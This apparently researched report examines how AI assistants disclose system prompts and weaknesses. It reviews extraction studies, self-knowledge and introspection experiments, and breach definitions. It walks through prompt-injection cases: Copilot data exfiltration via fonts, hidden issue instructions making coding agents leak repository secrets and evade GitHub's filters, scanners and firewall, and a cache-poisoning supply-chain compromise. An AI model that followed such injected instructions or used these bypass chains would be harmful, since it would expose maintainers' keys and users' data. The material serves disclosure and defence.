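He relied more on an assistant's suggestions in his work on Microsoft Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer Copilot, neither of which is a coding product. Copilot refused to list its tools when he asked directly, but it named them when he asked for the list as a structured document. One name made him wonder whether Copilot could display web pages inside the chat, and he found that it could.

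As in the CoSnitch attack, a request to an outside server could carry stolen data in its address. Copilot removed ordinary images from the pages it displayed, so Rehberger asked it to write a page that tried to load an outside resource in as many ways as it could. One of them, a background image defined in the page's style sheet, worked. He kept searching with Copilot, which came up with a method based on fonts. The font method worked in more places because Microsoft had looser rules on where fonts could come from.

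Copilot therefore did help, and Rehberger credits it with finding both bypasses, though he has no screenshot of the first exchange. But its suggestions required only general knowledge of how web pages work. Rehberger tried the methods to find out which ones Microsoft had failed to block, and he does not report that Copilot knew. In the CoSnitch conversation, by contrast, Copilot named an undocumented feature of its own product.

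Rehberger supplied the rest of the attack. He put instructions in a Word document that made Copilot find an email and place its contents in the font's address, and he added a phrase that made Copilot open the page without a click from the user. He reported the vulnerability (CVE-2026-24299) to Microsoft on 16 October 2025. Microsoft reproduced it in November, paid him a reward in December and completed the fix on 5 March 2026.

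### Measured extraction rates

Individual cases show that extraction is possible. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to try to measure how often it works. The project grew out of a simple test in which they asked Claude Code for its system prompt and immediately received all 6,973 tokens of it.

Claude Code passes some tasks to subagents, which have their own prompts and narrower duties. The subagents initially refused the same request, but they disclosed their prompts after the researchers told Claude Code to use a strategy designed for extraction. One set of instructions restricted a subagent to reading files, and another banned certain destructive operations. The researchers compared the text for one subagent with a copy that others had recovered by decompiling the program. The wording differed, but the similarity in meaning was 0.94, where 1 is a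 perfect match.

For the larger experiment, they gave a coding agent 28 techniques, of which 14 use a single message and 14 need a longer conversation. They wrote the techniques themselves, and the agent learned only which ones to choose for each target. It gave every technique a score:

score = average success so far + √2 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of attempts so far, and n is the number that used this technique. The second part is larger for techniques the agent has rarely tried, so the agent keeps exploring instead of settling on an early favourite.

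The agent had 20 attempts at each of 41 commercial models, which it reached through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Zheng and colleagues report a 100% success rate, with an average of 2.8 turns of conversation per model. Models available only through their makers' services took 4.8 turns, and community-modified models took 1.3. A single question about the model's own instructions was enough for 33 of the 41.

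The 100% figure depends on an unusual definition of success. For most of the models, the researchers had no copy of the real prompt, so they used software that converts a text's meaning into numbers to compare each model's answers, both across repeated uses of one technique and across different techniques. They counted an extraction as a success if the average similarity was at least 0.7. The researchers acknowledge that this measures whether the answers agree, not whether they are accurate. A model with no hidden prompt could pass this test by giving a similar generic description of itself each time.

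The paper rated only one extraction, from Grok, as verbatim (2% of the total). Another 29% contained detailed rules, while 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Output from 11 of the 41 models also named the wrong company as the developer, which the researchers attribute to text from other models in the training data.

Some evidence suggests that agreement between answers can indicate accuracy. The text obtained from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that its maker, xAI, has published. In tests with known prompts, agreement correlated closely with similarity to the real text (r = 0.94). The relationship is less certain for models whose prompts are unknown or that have none.

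The tests most relevant to developers used five finished products, four of them coding tools and the other a search assistant, Perplexity Sonar. Results were scored by their similarity to a reference prompt.

| Product | Similarity to the reference prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 0.87 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.68 |
| Codex CLI | 0.67 |
| Copilot CLI | 0.67 |
| Cursor | 0.62 |

A score of 0.67 means that the two texts are fairly similar in meaning, which could be true even if important conditions were missing. It doesn't mean that the agent recovered 67% of the prompt. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open source, so an outsider can check those results more easily than the others.

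The new system was not always better than simpler methods. On Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request scored 0.80, while the new system scored 0.76 with three attempts and needed five to score higher than the plain request. In a separate test of four models with a known prompt, an older collection of handwritten requests called Raccoon beat the new system on three models, though only narrowly on one. The new system did best on GPT-4o, which was the hardest target.

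## How can an assistant know its own weaknesses, and when is it right?

Most weaknesses are in the product code, which an assistant's model usually can't access, so a true statement about one must come from another source. In the CoSnitch case, Copilot's answers to Varonis described a real link parameter but included the false claim that it no longer worked. A tester judging a mixed answer like this has to work out where each part came from.

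### Where an answer can come from

The system prompt and the tool descriptions are the most dependable source, because the model can copy them. They reveal rules, tool names and sometimes new features. In the Embrace The Red post on Microsoft's Copilots, Rehberger noticed from the tool list that Microsoft had renamed some search tools and had given Microsoft 365 Copilot a tool for writing to long-term memory. You can't tell much about how a tool works from its name, though. One tool's name prompted him to try displaying web pages, but that tool was for documents, and the display turned out to be a separate feature. Copied text tends to have the same wording in every new conversation, and it may contain details that the model could not have learned in training, such as today's date.

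An assistant can learn much more from files and web pages, including how the product's own code works if somebody supplies that code, as Beber did with Claude Code. When a coding assistant displays its tool calls, the tester can easily see that it used one of these sources. The tester can also change a harmless detail in the file and ask again. If the answer changes to match, it came from the file.

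A model's training data can include public documents about published features, old bugs and a company's usual way of naming things. This knowledge goes out of date, and a model may attach it to the wrong product. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 11 models named the wrong developer. Six of them never gave the right one, however they were asked, and three corrected themselves when the researchers confronted them with details of the service they were running on. Many vendors sell direct access to the model, so a tester can ask it the same question outside the product. If the answer is the same, the model didn't need the product's instructions to produce it.

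A model can also infer how a product probably works from how similar software works, as Copilot did when it suggested ways for Rehberger to load outside resources. A tester can check for this by describing the product to an unrelated model and seeing whether it makes the same suggestions.

An assistant can confabulate any of the above, including exact names and dates. Invented details often change from one new conversation to the next, but a model can also repeat the same invention. A better check is to ask about a feature the tester has made up. If the assistant invents a history for it, its account of a real feature deserves little trust.

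### Copilot's statement about the parameter

Several of these sources could explain Copilot's answers to Varonis. Copilot's instructions, or an internal document it could retrieve, may have included an outdated note that the parameter was off. Somebody outside Microsoft may have written about the parameter before the model's training ended. Copilot may also have guessed the parameter's name, which is an ordinary programming term for what it does. In that case, the history and the list of protections could have been made up, and some of those protections may never have existed.

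If Copilot's answer came from a note in its instructions, it should give the same answer in every new conversation. If the answer was a guess, other companies' assistants should also give it. Varonis published no comparison across conversations or assistants.

Copilot's error in saying the parameter no longer worked is easier to explain. The web page handled the link, and nothing Varonis describes would have shown the model whether a prompt was typed or came from the parameter. Copilot could repeat or invent a claim that the parameter had stopped working, but it couldn't observe this from inside the conversation.

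### Checking an extracted prompt

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, developed a way to check extractions using prompts they already had. They set up 11 language models with secret prompts from three collections, 853 test prompts in all, and tried to get them back. They wrote five requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Each request went to a fresh conversation. (GPT-4 itself received only the 15 most effective requests, to save money.)

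The researchers reasoned that if many differently worded requests produce the same text, the model is less likely to have made it up. They trained a small model on 16,000 earlier extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt an answer contained, based on how well it agreed with the other answers. Their guess was the answer with the highest estimate, and they counted it as approximately correct if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in order.

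By that measure, they recovered 68% of the prompts from the weakest model, Alpaca-7B, 86% from GPT-4 and 95% from the largest Llama 2 chat model. For GPT-4, the figure fell to 63% when every sentence had to match exactly. The confidence estimates were good. When the estimate was above 90%, the guess was right more than nine times in ten for most models, and eight times in ten for Alpaca-7B. But the models date from 2023, and many of the prompts were short. Those from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, had at most 256 tokens, while Claude Code's prompt has almost 7,000.

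Prompts extracted from commercial products are harder to check because the originals are rarely public. Zhang and colleagues asked for the prompts in other languages and translated the answers back into English. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they could compare the result with a version that was public on 4 March 2024. The extracted prompt lacked three sentences from the public version, had one extra, and gave the date as 13 March. The model's training data ended in August 2023, so the date almost certainly came from the prompt. Extractions in several languages had the same differences, so the researchers suggested that Anthropic had edited the prompt after 4 March. If so, the extraction was right, and it differed from the public version because that version was out of date.

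Agreement is weaker evidence when the text is generic. To illustrate a successful extraction, Zheng and colleagues give two answers in which an assistant calls itself helpful, harmless and honest and says it declines illegal requests. The two answers score 0.891 for similarity, above the 0.7 threshold for success. The paper's 100% success rate also depends heavily on that threshold, falling to 73% at 0.8 and 46% at 0.85.

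Even a comparison with the true original can mislead. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. They compared it with a version that tells the agent to refuse all three tasks, and with a faithful paraphrase in a different layout. On ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared word order, the refusal version scored 84 out of 100 and the paraphrase 27. The refusal version also scored higher on BERTScore, which is designed to take meaning into account, by 97 to 87.

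Li and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the meaning of whole sentences and to count how many of the prompt's key terms an extraction recovers. Their examples show that these measures have gaps too. From a secret prompt for a warehouse stock-control bot, an older attack obtained little more than a blank report form, yet it scored 83 for sentence meaning. Li and colleagues' new method scored 85 and recovered every key term, but its version also told the bot to consider supplier reliability and regulatory compliance, which the real prompt doesn't mention. The key-term score doesn't penalise additions, even confabulated rules.

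A new method recovered an average of 31% of the key terms across 150 prompts given to GPT-4o, compared with 17% for plain requests. In a pilot test, a simple attack did worse as prompts got longer and more complex. A coding assistant's prompt is usually long and full of tool definitions, so a tester should expect gaps in the extracted text.

Testers can also check extracted text by giving it to a model as its system prompt and seeing whether the model then behaves like the product. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to identify which of six candidate models was behind a service, and were right 72% of the time. A single rule is simpler to test directly. If the text says that the assistant runs a certain command without approval, the tester can ask it to run that command in an empty folder.

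### Experiments on introspection

Much of what an assistant says about itself could in principle come from introspection, in which the model reports its own internal state instead of repeating what it has read. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a strict standard for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must represent the state internally before putting it into words. A model that correctly says it is a transformer, the usual design for language models, does not meet this standard if it merely learned the sentence in training.

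Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested several Claude models by changing their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. To find the pattern for a concept such as "all capitals", he recorded the activations for a text in capitals and subtracted those for an ordinary text. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported something related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it.

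The best models, Opus 4 and 4.1, did this about 20% of the time when the pattern was injected at the right strength and in the right part of the network. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have made up the other details in their reports, such as how the injected thought felt. Copilot's statement was also correct at its core with doubtful additions, although it was about a web page and not about Copilot's activations.

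Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel question whether such models detect the injection itself or only that something is unusual (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026). They added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four openly available models often reported an injection in those trials too, even after the researchers had explained the difference. Lindsey's model might have done better, but Singh and colleagues could not test it because outsiders can't access it.

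*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports evidence more favourable to introspection. It changed models' internal states without changing the visible text, and concludes that the models process information about those states before they answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence that models have privileged access to their own states mixed.

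For security, a model's ability to predict its own behaviour matters more. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured this ability with nine sets of tests, covering behaviour such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects, breaking a policy or lying under pressure. They asked models from six companies to predict how often they would do these things, and correlated the predictions with what the models did. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked the situations perfectly, and 0 would mean that its predictions were no help.

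| What the researchers asked the model | Correlation with its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its own behaviour, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own behaviour, with its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| Its own behaviour, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The behaviour of capable AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |

The models predicted slightly more accurately when the question wasn't about them. Other models' predictions about themselves were a better guide still, with a correlation of 0.35. This suggests that the models were drawing on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. They were also biased in their own favour, predicting less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. A developer who asks an assistant whether it would ever run a dangerous command will therefore probably get a reassuring answer, whether or not it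 is true.

Models also make mistakes when predicting what code they will write. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write a function that finds the largest item in a list. Two of its five attempts used a loop, which is code that repeats a step. When the researchers added a request for three extra variables whose names resembled loop commands, all five attempts used a loop. Opus had predicted that the request would make no difference. On another task, it gave a 92% chance that its code would use at least one of several listed built-in functions, but only one of five attempts did. Training improved such predictions in three families of open models, though the researchers found no consistent sign that the improvement came from introspection.

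Asking models directly for their weaknesses does not work well either. When *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, nearly all of them wrote questions they could answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its chances of completing tasks, though most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would complete.

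A model's behaviour can reveal weaknesses that its statements don't. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compared image-question-answering models' predictions about their weak areas with the probabilities they gave to their answers while answering. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave probabilities that matched its actual strengths and weaknesses quite closely, scoring 0.78, while its stated predictions scored −0.03. A tester may therefore learn more by watching an assistant attempt a task than by asking how well it would do.

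All of these experiments concern the model itself. Even perfect introspection would not reveal whether a web page still accepts an old parameter, because that fact isn't in the model's activations.

### How useful an unreliable hint can be

An assistant that is usually wrong can still save an attacker a lot of work. In an invented case, a tester has a list of 10,000 plausible parameter names, and exactly one of them is live. A name picked at random has a 0.01% chance of working. The assistant suggests five names from the list, with a 20% chance that the live one is among them. On average, each try then succeeds with a probability of:

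0.20 × 1/5 = 0.04, or 4%

That is 400 times better than a random guess, although four lists in five are worthless and 24 of every 25 names are wrong.

How many tries the tester saves depends on what the assistant suggests after a list fails. A random search takes about 5,000 tries on average. If every new conversation produces a new list with its own 20% chance of containing the live name, the average falls to 23 tries, made up of four failed lists of five names and three tries on the next list. If the assistant keeps suggesting the same five names, the tester has to search at random after the first list, and the average falls only to about 4,000.

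How much time the assistant saves also depends on how quickly a researcher can try each name. A script that opens one link a second would get through 5,000 names in less than an hour and a half, so the assistant would not save much time. It would save far more if each try took a researcher ten minutes, or if the product blocked anyone who opened too many links.

The list is much less useful to a developer who asks the same assistant to check the product for weaknesses. An attacker needs only one name that works and loses a little time on the others, but the developer needs to know that no live parameter is left. After trying all five names without success, the developer still has 9,995 to check.

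## Where does manipulation end and a breach begin?

Talking an assistant into revealing something is usually only manipulation. A breach begins when someone gets past a restriction that the system enforces and reaches something that belongs to someone else. That may happen later, by other means, or never. The official definitions broadly support this distinction, but they differ on points that matter for AI assistants.

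### The official definitions

NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that a threat could exploit. The CVE programme, which catalogues vulnerabilities, uses a stricter definition. The weakness must be in a product, and exploiting it must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three kinds of damage Microsoft rated for CoSnitch. The definition also mentions conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one.

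An incident is an event, whereas a vulnerability can exist for years without anyone using it. NIST defines an incident as an event that actually or potentially endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies. This is broad enough to include a user breaking a chatbot's terms of service by getting it to recite its instructions, even if they contain nothing of interest.

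The official definitions of a breach are narrower. NIST's catalogue of security controls defines one as a case where someone without authorisation gets, or potentially gets, access to personally identifiable information, or where an authorised user looks at it for an unauthorised purpose. Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, that data.

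Under both definitions, stealing a company's source code or publishing keys is not necessarily a breach, because the stolen material may contain no personal data. Security professionals generally use the word more broadly, for any actual crossing of a security boundary that exposes, alters or destroys something the intruder had no right to access. The broader meaning suits coding assistants better, since they handle code and keys more often than customer records.

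NIST counts potential access as a breach, so an exposed file may qualify before anyone knows whether a stranger opened it. The GDPR requires an actual result, such as the loss or disclosure of personal data, but it expressly includes accidents, so a breach doesn't need an attacker.

### Four questions

The definitions suggest four questions about any exchange with an assistant:

- Was the speaker entitled to the information?
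- Did anything cross an enforced boundary?
- Did anything change or happen outside the speaker's own session?
- Did anyone else suffer harm?

Entitlement matters because both definitions of a breach depend on authorisation. A developer has it for their own key, and a stranger doesn't.

The question about boundaries comes from the CVE programme's reference to security policy and the GDPR's requirement of a breach of security. The word "enforced" makes this test stricter than the CVE programme's, which accepts an implicit policy. A system prompt that tells the model to keep something secret is only an instruction that the model may not follow. A server that requires the right login before sending a file enforces a boundary whatever anyone types to the model.

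Effects outside the session matter because someone who deletes files without reading them has still done damage. None of the definitions requires harm to a person, but asking whether anyone was harmed helps separate a researcher's test from an attack that uses the same flaw.

The table applies the questions to six situations, from an ordinary answer to an attack on another person.

| What happens | Entitled to the information? | Enforced boundary crossed? | Effect outside the session? | Harm to someone else? | Best description |
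|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant explains a safeguard | Usually | No | No | No | Ordinary use |
| It prints its system prompt | Depends on the operator | No | No | Rarely | Disclosure, possibly an incident |
| It prints a credential left in that prompt | No | Not until someone uses it | Not yet | Possibly later | Incident |
| It invents a flaw | There is no real information | No | No | Only wasted time | Confabulation |
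| A researcher tests a disclosed flaw on their own account | Yes, the data is theirs | Yes, as a test | Possibly, on the researcher's own server | No | Demonstrated vulnerability |
| Someone uses the flaw on another person's session | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breach |

Whether extracting a system prompt counts as a breach depends on whether the operator has published it. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude chat service, with an archive going back to July 2024, as Willison notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). A user who extracted one of those prompts from the chat service would have disclosed nothing secret. Extracting a prompt that a company treats as a trade secret might count as an incident.

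The credential is the hardest case. The operator put the key in the prompt, which the model can copy to anyone, so printing it doesn't bypass any protection. If a user then logs in to a customer database with the key, that is a breach. Under the GDPR, a breach may occur earlier, when the assistant prints the information. If the prompt had contained a customer's phone number instead of a key, printing it to a stranger would disclose personal data without authorisation, and the operator could have a personal data breach even though nobody had attacked anything.

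An invented flaw discloses nothing, but the person who receives it can't tell from the answer whether the flaw is real. A vendor may spend hours investigating a false report, and an operator who assumes every such answer is invented may miss a real disclosure like Copilot's.

### When injected text becomes a vulnerability

Whether prompt manipulation is itself a vulnerability is disputed. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, calls prompt injection a weakness and not a vulnerability, because the person who passes text to an agent has to check it first. He reports that GitHub takes a similar view of injection on its own. This distinction is hard to maintain under NIST's definition, which treats any exploitable weakness as a vulnerability. It is easier to maintain under the CVE programme's definition, which also requires the weakness to have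 a harmful effect in a product.

Khan's own case shows what can separate manipulation from a breach. In May 2025 GitHub released a Copilot agent that can propose code to resolve an issue (a bug report or request filed on a project). Anyone can file an issue on a public project, but a maintainer has to assign it to Copilot. Khan hid extra instructions in the address of a link inside an ordinary feature request. Most maintainers would probably have missed them, but a careful one could have found them.

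He then found a way to make checking impossible. The attacker files a harmless issue. Once the maintainer assigns it to Copilot, the attacker edits the text before Copilot reads it, then restores the original and deletes the record of the edit. The whole swap can take seconds.

The injected text told Copilot to add a workflow, an automated job that GitHub runs when something happens in the project. GitHub required a maintainer's approval when Copilot triggered a workflow, but not when an outsider triggered one that Copilot had written. The outsider could do that by opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and the workflow then ran with access to the project's secrets.

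Khan reported this on 21 May 2025. GitHub closed that trigger within two days, fixed the timing problem in July and paid him a bounty for what he describes as a "High" severity report. The injected instructions were much the same with or without the timing trick. The complete chain was a vulnerability because it gave an outsider access that GitHub's approval rule was supposed to prevent.

### Was Copilot breached or "played"?

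Varonis sums up its conversation with Copilot as "Copilot wasn't breached; it was played." This describes the conversation accurately, because the researchers typed questions into their own session and received text. They changed nothing and affected no other user.

Varonis also applies the idea to the whole attack, which it says works by exploiting trust, "not by breaking anything". There is a reasonable case for this, since the user had authorised Copilot to read the mail, Gmail released the mail to an authorised service, and Copilot fetched a web address, as it does every day. But Varonis explains that Copilot treated every request to a connected account as started by the user, which was no longer true under the attack. The boundary lay between the account holder and whoever wrote the link, so a stranger who used such a link to take a real user's mail would have caused a breach, even though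 every component had worked as usual.

Another view is that the questioning was ordinary reconnaissance, the gathering of information before a test or attack. Security testers read the documentation, look through the code a website sends to the browser, and try unusual inputs. Asking the product how it works is one more method, and arguably needs no special name. Rehberger treats prompt extraction as a routine first step in his work on coding assistants. On this view, the flaw in the link was the whole security problem, because knowing about the parameter would not have helped an attacker if the website had ignored it.

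That argument is most convincing if Copilot's information, whose source is still unknown, was public or guessed. If it came from a confidential internal document, Copilot gave the researchers something they couldn't have looked up themselves.

People who regard any unintended disclosure as a loss of confidentiality would still count the conversation as a security event. They can point out that the CVE programme recognises implicit policies, that NIST's definition of an incident includes potential harm, and that the GDPR covers accidents. They can also argue that an operator that waits for harm before investigating may be too late, because it can't take back what an assistant has told a stranger.

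It is often unclear what an operator meant to keep secret. Companies rarely publish a list of the facts their assistants must not mention, and the same text may be a secret at one company and documentation at another. If every unplanned answer counted as a loss of confidentiality, operators would record many incidents in which the assistant revealed only harmless instructions, such as to be polite. It seems reasonable for an operator to log a disclosure and check whether it is true, but to rate its severity by what someone could do with it.

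Microsoft avoids the dispute by classifying the flaw in the product, not the conversation. In its record, "Information Disclosure" means that the vulnerability could expose other people's information, not that Copilot disclosed facts about itself. This follows from the severity ratings, which assume that a victim takes part in the attack. Someone questioning Copilot in their own session doesn't need a victim.

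Varonis's sentence and Microsoft's record are compatible. The sentence misleads only if readers take it as a judgment of what an attacker could have done with the link.

### Comment and Control

Coding agents can cause more damage than a chat assistant because they run commands, often in places where a project keeps its keys. GitHub stores secrets for a project's workflows to use and normally hides them from outside contributors. *Comment And Control* (2026) describes how the security researcher Aonan Guan, working partly with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, made three agents post such secrets where he could read them. The attack needs no channel outside GitHub to direct the agents.

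Guan began with Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems. The software inserted each pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands on a machine where the project's keys were available. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to run a harmless command and report the result as a security finding. Claude ran it, and the software posted the result as a comment.

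According to Lyons (2026) in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, Guan reported the flaw in October 2025, and Anthropic asked whether he could obtain anything more sensitive. He showed that the same method could expose the project's key for Anthropic's service and a GitHub access token. An attacker could then have changed the title to something innocent and deleted the comment.

Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its key as a public comment after the researchers added a false section that described itself as trusted. GitHub's Copilot agent took more work, because GitHub had put three further protections in the software around the model:

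- A filter removed secrets from the environment of the commands that Copilot ran, but those commands could still read them from other programs on the same machine.
- A scanner looked for text in the usual format of GitHub's tokens, so it missed tokens that Copilot had encoded.
- A firewall limited network traffic but had to allow GitHub itself, so the tokens could leave inside an ordinary pull request.

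The instructions to Copilot were in a hidden comment, which a maintainer would not see in the issue's normal view. Khan had written that, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot does not act on hidden comments. If that was still the rule when Guan ran his test, the software did not enforce a boundary that its documentation described.

The agents obtained these secrets by running commands that an outsider had supplied, not by revealing something they already knew under questioning. The outsider had no right to the keys, which crossed a boundary that GitHub normally enforces. But Guan points to a demonstration repository, and the accounts name no victim, so the work demonstrated vulnerabilities rather than a known breach. Doing the same to someone else's project would have been a breach.

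Not every project was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from a workflow when the pull request comes from a fork, which is an outsider's copy of the project. The example set-up in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer* uses a trigger with this default, so an outsider could not steal a key through a pull request there, but the reviewer would have no key to work with either. According to VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, most AI agent integrations use a different trigger that supplies secrets. Guan says only that some projects use it.

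### What the vendors said about it

Anthropic rated the flaw "critical", raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub paid $500 after first closing the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan had to show from Copilot's code that GitHub had tried to keep those secrets from the agent. GitHub then classified the problem as a known architectural limitation, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

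None of the three companies had issued a CVE number or a public advisory when Guan published, according to Lyons and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. The flaws could still be vulnerabilities, since Anthropic's own score was close to the maximum. Vendors can also change their practice. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reported that Anthropic had assigned CVE-2026-54316 for later prompt injection findings in Claude Code.

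VentureBeat's headline adds that one vendor's system card "predicted" the attack. The article means the card for Claude Opus 4.7, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Willison gives the model's release date as 16 April 2026, the day after Guan published and about six months after he had told Anthropic, so the card could have acknowledged the weakness but not predicted the attack.

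The documentation warns that the product is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should be used only on pull requests that users trust. Lyons reports that Anthropic updated this section in November, after Guan's report, and VentureBeat also reports a clarification after the disclosure. Neither account shows that the warning was there before October, so the claim that Anthropic had warned users beforehand is unproven.

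An earlier warning would have changed who was responsible more than what happened. A project that ignored clear advice would deserve some of the blame, but a stranger who took its keys would still have had no right to them. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) objects to this division of responsibility, arguing that vendors who call such flaws expected behaviour leave customers to secure the products.

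SecurityWeek, citing Guan, also reports that Google responded by adding instructions to Gemini's system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one command. Guan believes the attack on Claude would still work with different wording, though he did not try a full bypass after the change.

### The compromised Cline package

An attack on Cline, the coding assistant that Mindgard had audited in 2025, put an unauthorised program on other people's machines. In December 2025, Cline's developers added a GitHub workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of how the workflow exposed the keys used to publish its software.

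Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. Its title went into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. An attacker could therefore write a title that made Claude install the attacker's package. As Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026), the package could run a script during installation, before Claude had a chance to inspect the code.

The sorting workflow could not change Cline's source code or publish anything. But it shared a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which would make GitHub delete the older files. The attacker could then save harmful files under the names that the nightly workflow expected. The next time the nightly workflow ran, it would load those files and give the attacker access to the publishing keys, which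 could also publish Cline's regular versions.

Prompt injection provided only the initial access. The rest of the attack relied on the shared cache and on keys that granted more access than the nightly versions needed.

Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company several more times. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also replaced its keys, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line program. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working keys for npm and another registry. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old keys.

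On 17 February, someone used the surviving key to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Its only change was to also install OpenClaw, a separate open-source program, on the user's machine. Likhith (2026), writing for the security firm StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline's maintainers marked the version as one to avoid. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated systems also download packages.

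Likhith calls the added script malicious. Rizwan emphasises that OpenClaw is a legitimate program, that the main Cline program was unchanged from the previous version, and that nobody accessed user data. Both descriptions are understandable, because OpenClaw was harmless in itself but users had not agreed to install it.

By the four questions, this was a breach. The publisher had no right to the key, used it to get past npm's access control, and changed software that other people then installed. The harm was small, though users had an unwanted program to remove and Cline had to audit two months of releases. If Rizwan is right that nobody accessed user data, the incident was probably not a personal data breach under the GDPR.

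Prompt injection probably played a part, but this is unproven. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, with signs of a cache-poisoning tool that he had published himself. He calls the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title but does not identify an issue that was used this way.

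### The altered Amazon Q code

In the Amazon Q case, an outsider got into the product's code before any model read the harmful instructions. Amazon kept the code for Q Developer, its AI coding assistant, in a public GitHub repository. Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret*, which relies on a report by 404 Media, says somebody submitted a pull request there in late June 2025. The request looked like a normal update but contained instructions for the assistant to return a computer to a nearly empty state. According to the article, Amazon approved the request without noticing the instructions.

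In the article's account of the events, the hacker, not the assistant, wrote the instructions and got them into the product's code. Nobody had to persuade the assistant to reveal anything. The article also says that the hacker "tricked the company's coding tool into creating malicious code", which doesn't match that account.

If Amazon did approve the change, the hacker manipulated human reviewers before trying to manipulate a model. Anyone may propose a change to a public project, so submitting the pull request crossed no boundary. But only Amazon had the right to decide what went into its product, and the hacker got harmful text past its reviewers by disguising it. This compromised the product's integrity even if no copy of the assistant ever obeyed the instructions.

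An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the incident affected no customer resources. By that account, the hacker altered a product without harming its users. Fortune discusses the case as an example of prompt injection, a term that describes the text the hacker inserted but not how it got into Amazon's code. A model trained to ignore hostile instructions might have protected customers' files, but it would not have stopped the hacker from adding the text.

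## How do vendors, security standards and the law treat it?

Microsoft and GitHub pay researchers who use an assistant to reach another person's data or bypass an enforced check. Neither pays for a manipulated answer on its own, and Microsoft does not count system prompt extraction as a vulnerability. US law is less settled. In lawsuits that began in 2025, a medical AI company alleged that prompt extraction was computer fraud and theft of trade secrets. The companies it sued have since settled or said they are about to settle.

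### What Microsoft and GitHub reward

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a guide for rating flaws in AI products, and the company still uses a revised version. The June 2026 version excludes extracting a service's system prompt, whether by questioning the service or by other means.

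The guide rates a prompt injection by its result. If an attacker can take another user's data or act in that user's name without the victim doing anything, the flaw is Critical. If the victim has to click something, it is Important, one level lower. By that rule CoSnitch should have been Important, but Microsoft rated it Critical. The advisory doesn't explain the difference. Under the guide, ratings can also depend on how easy a flaw is to exploit, and Microsoft classified CoSnitch as command injection, an older category than prompt injection.

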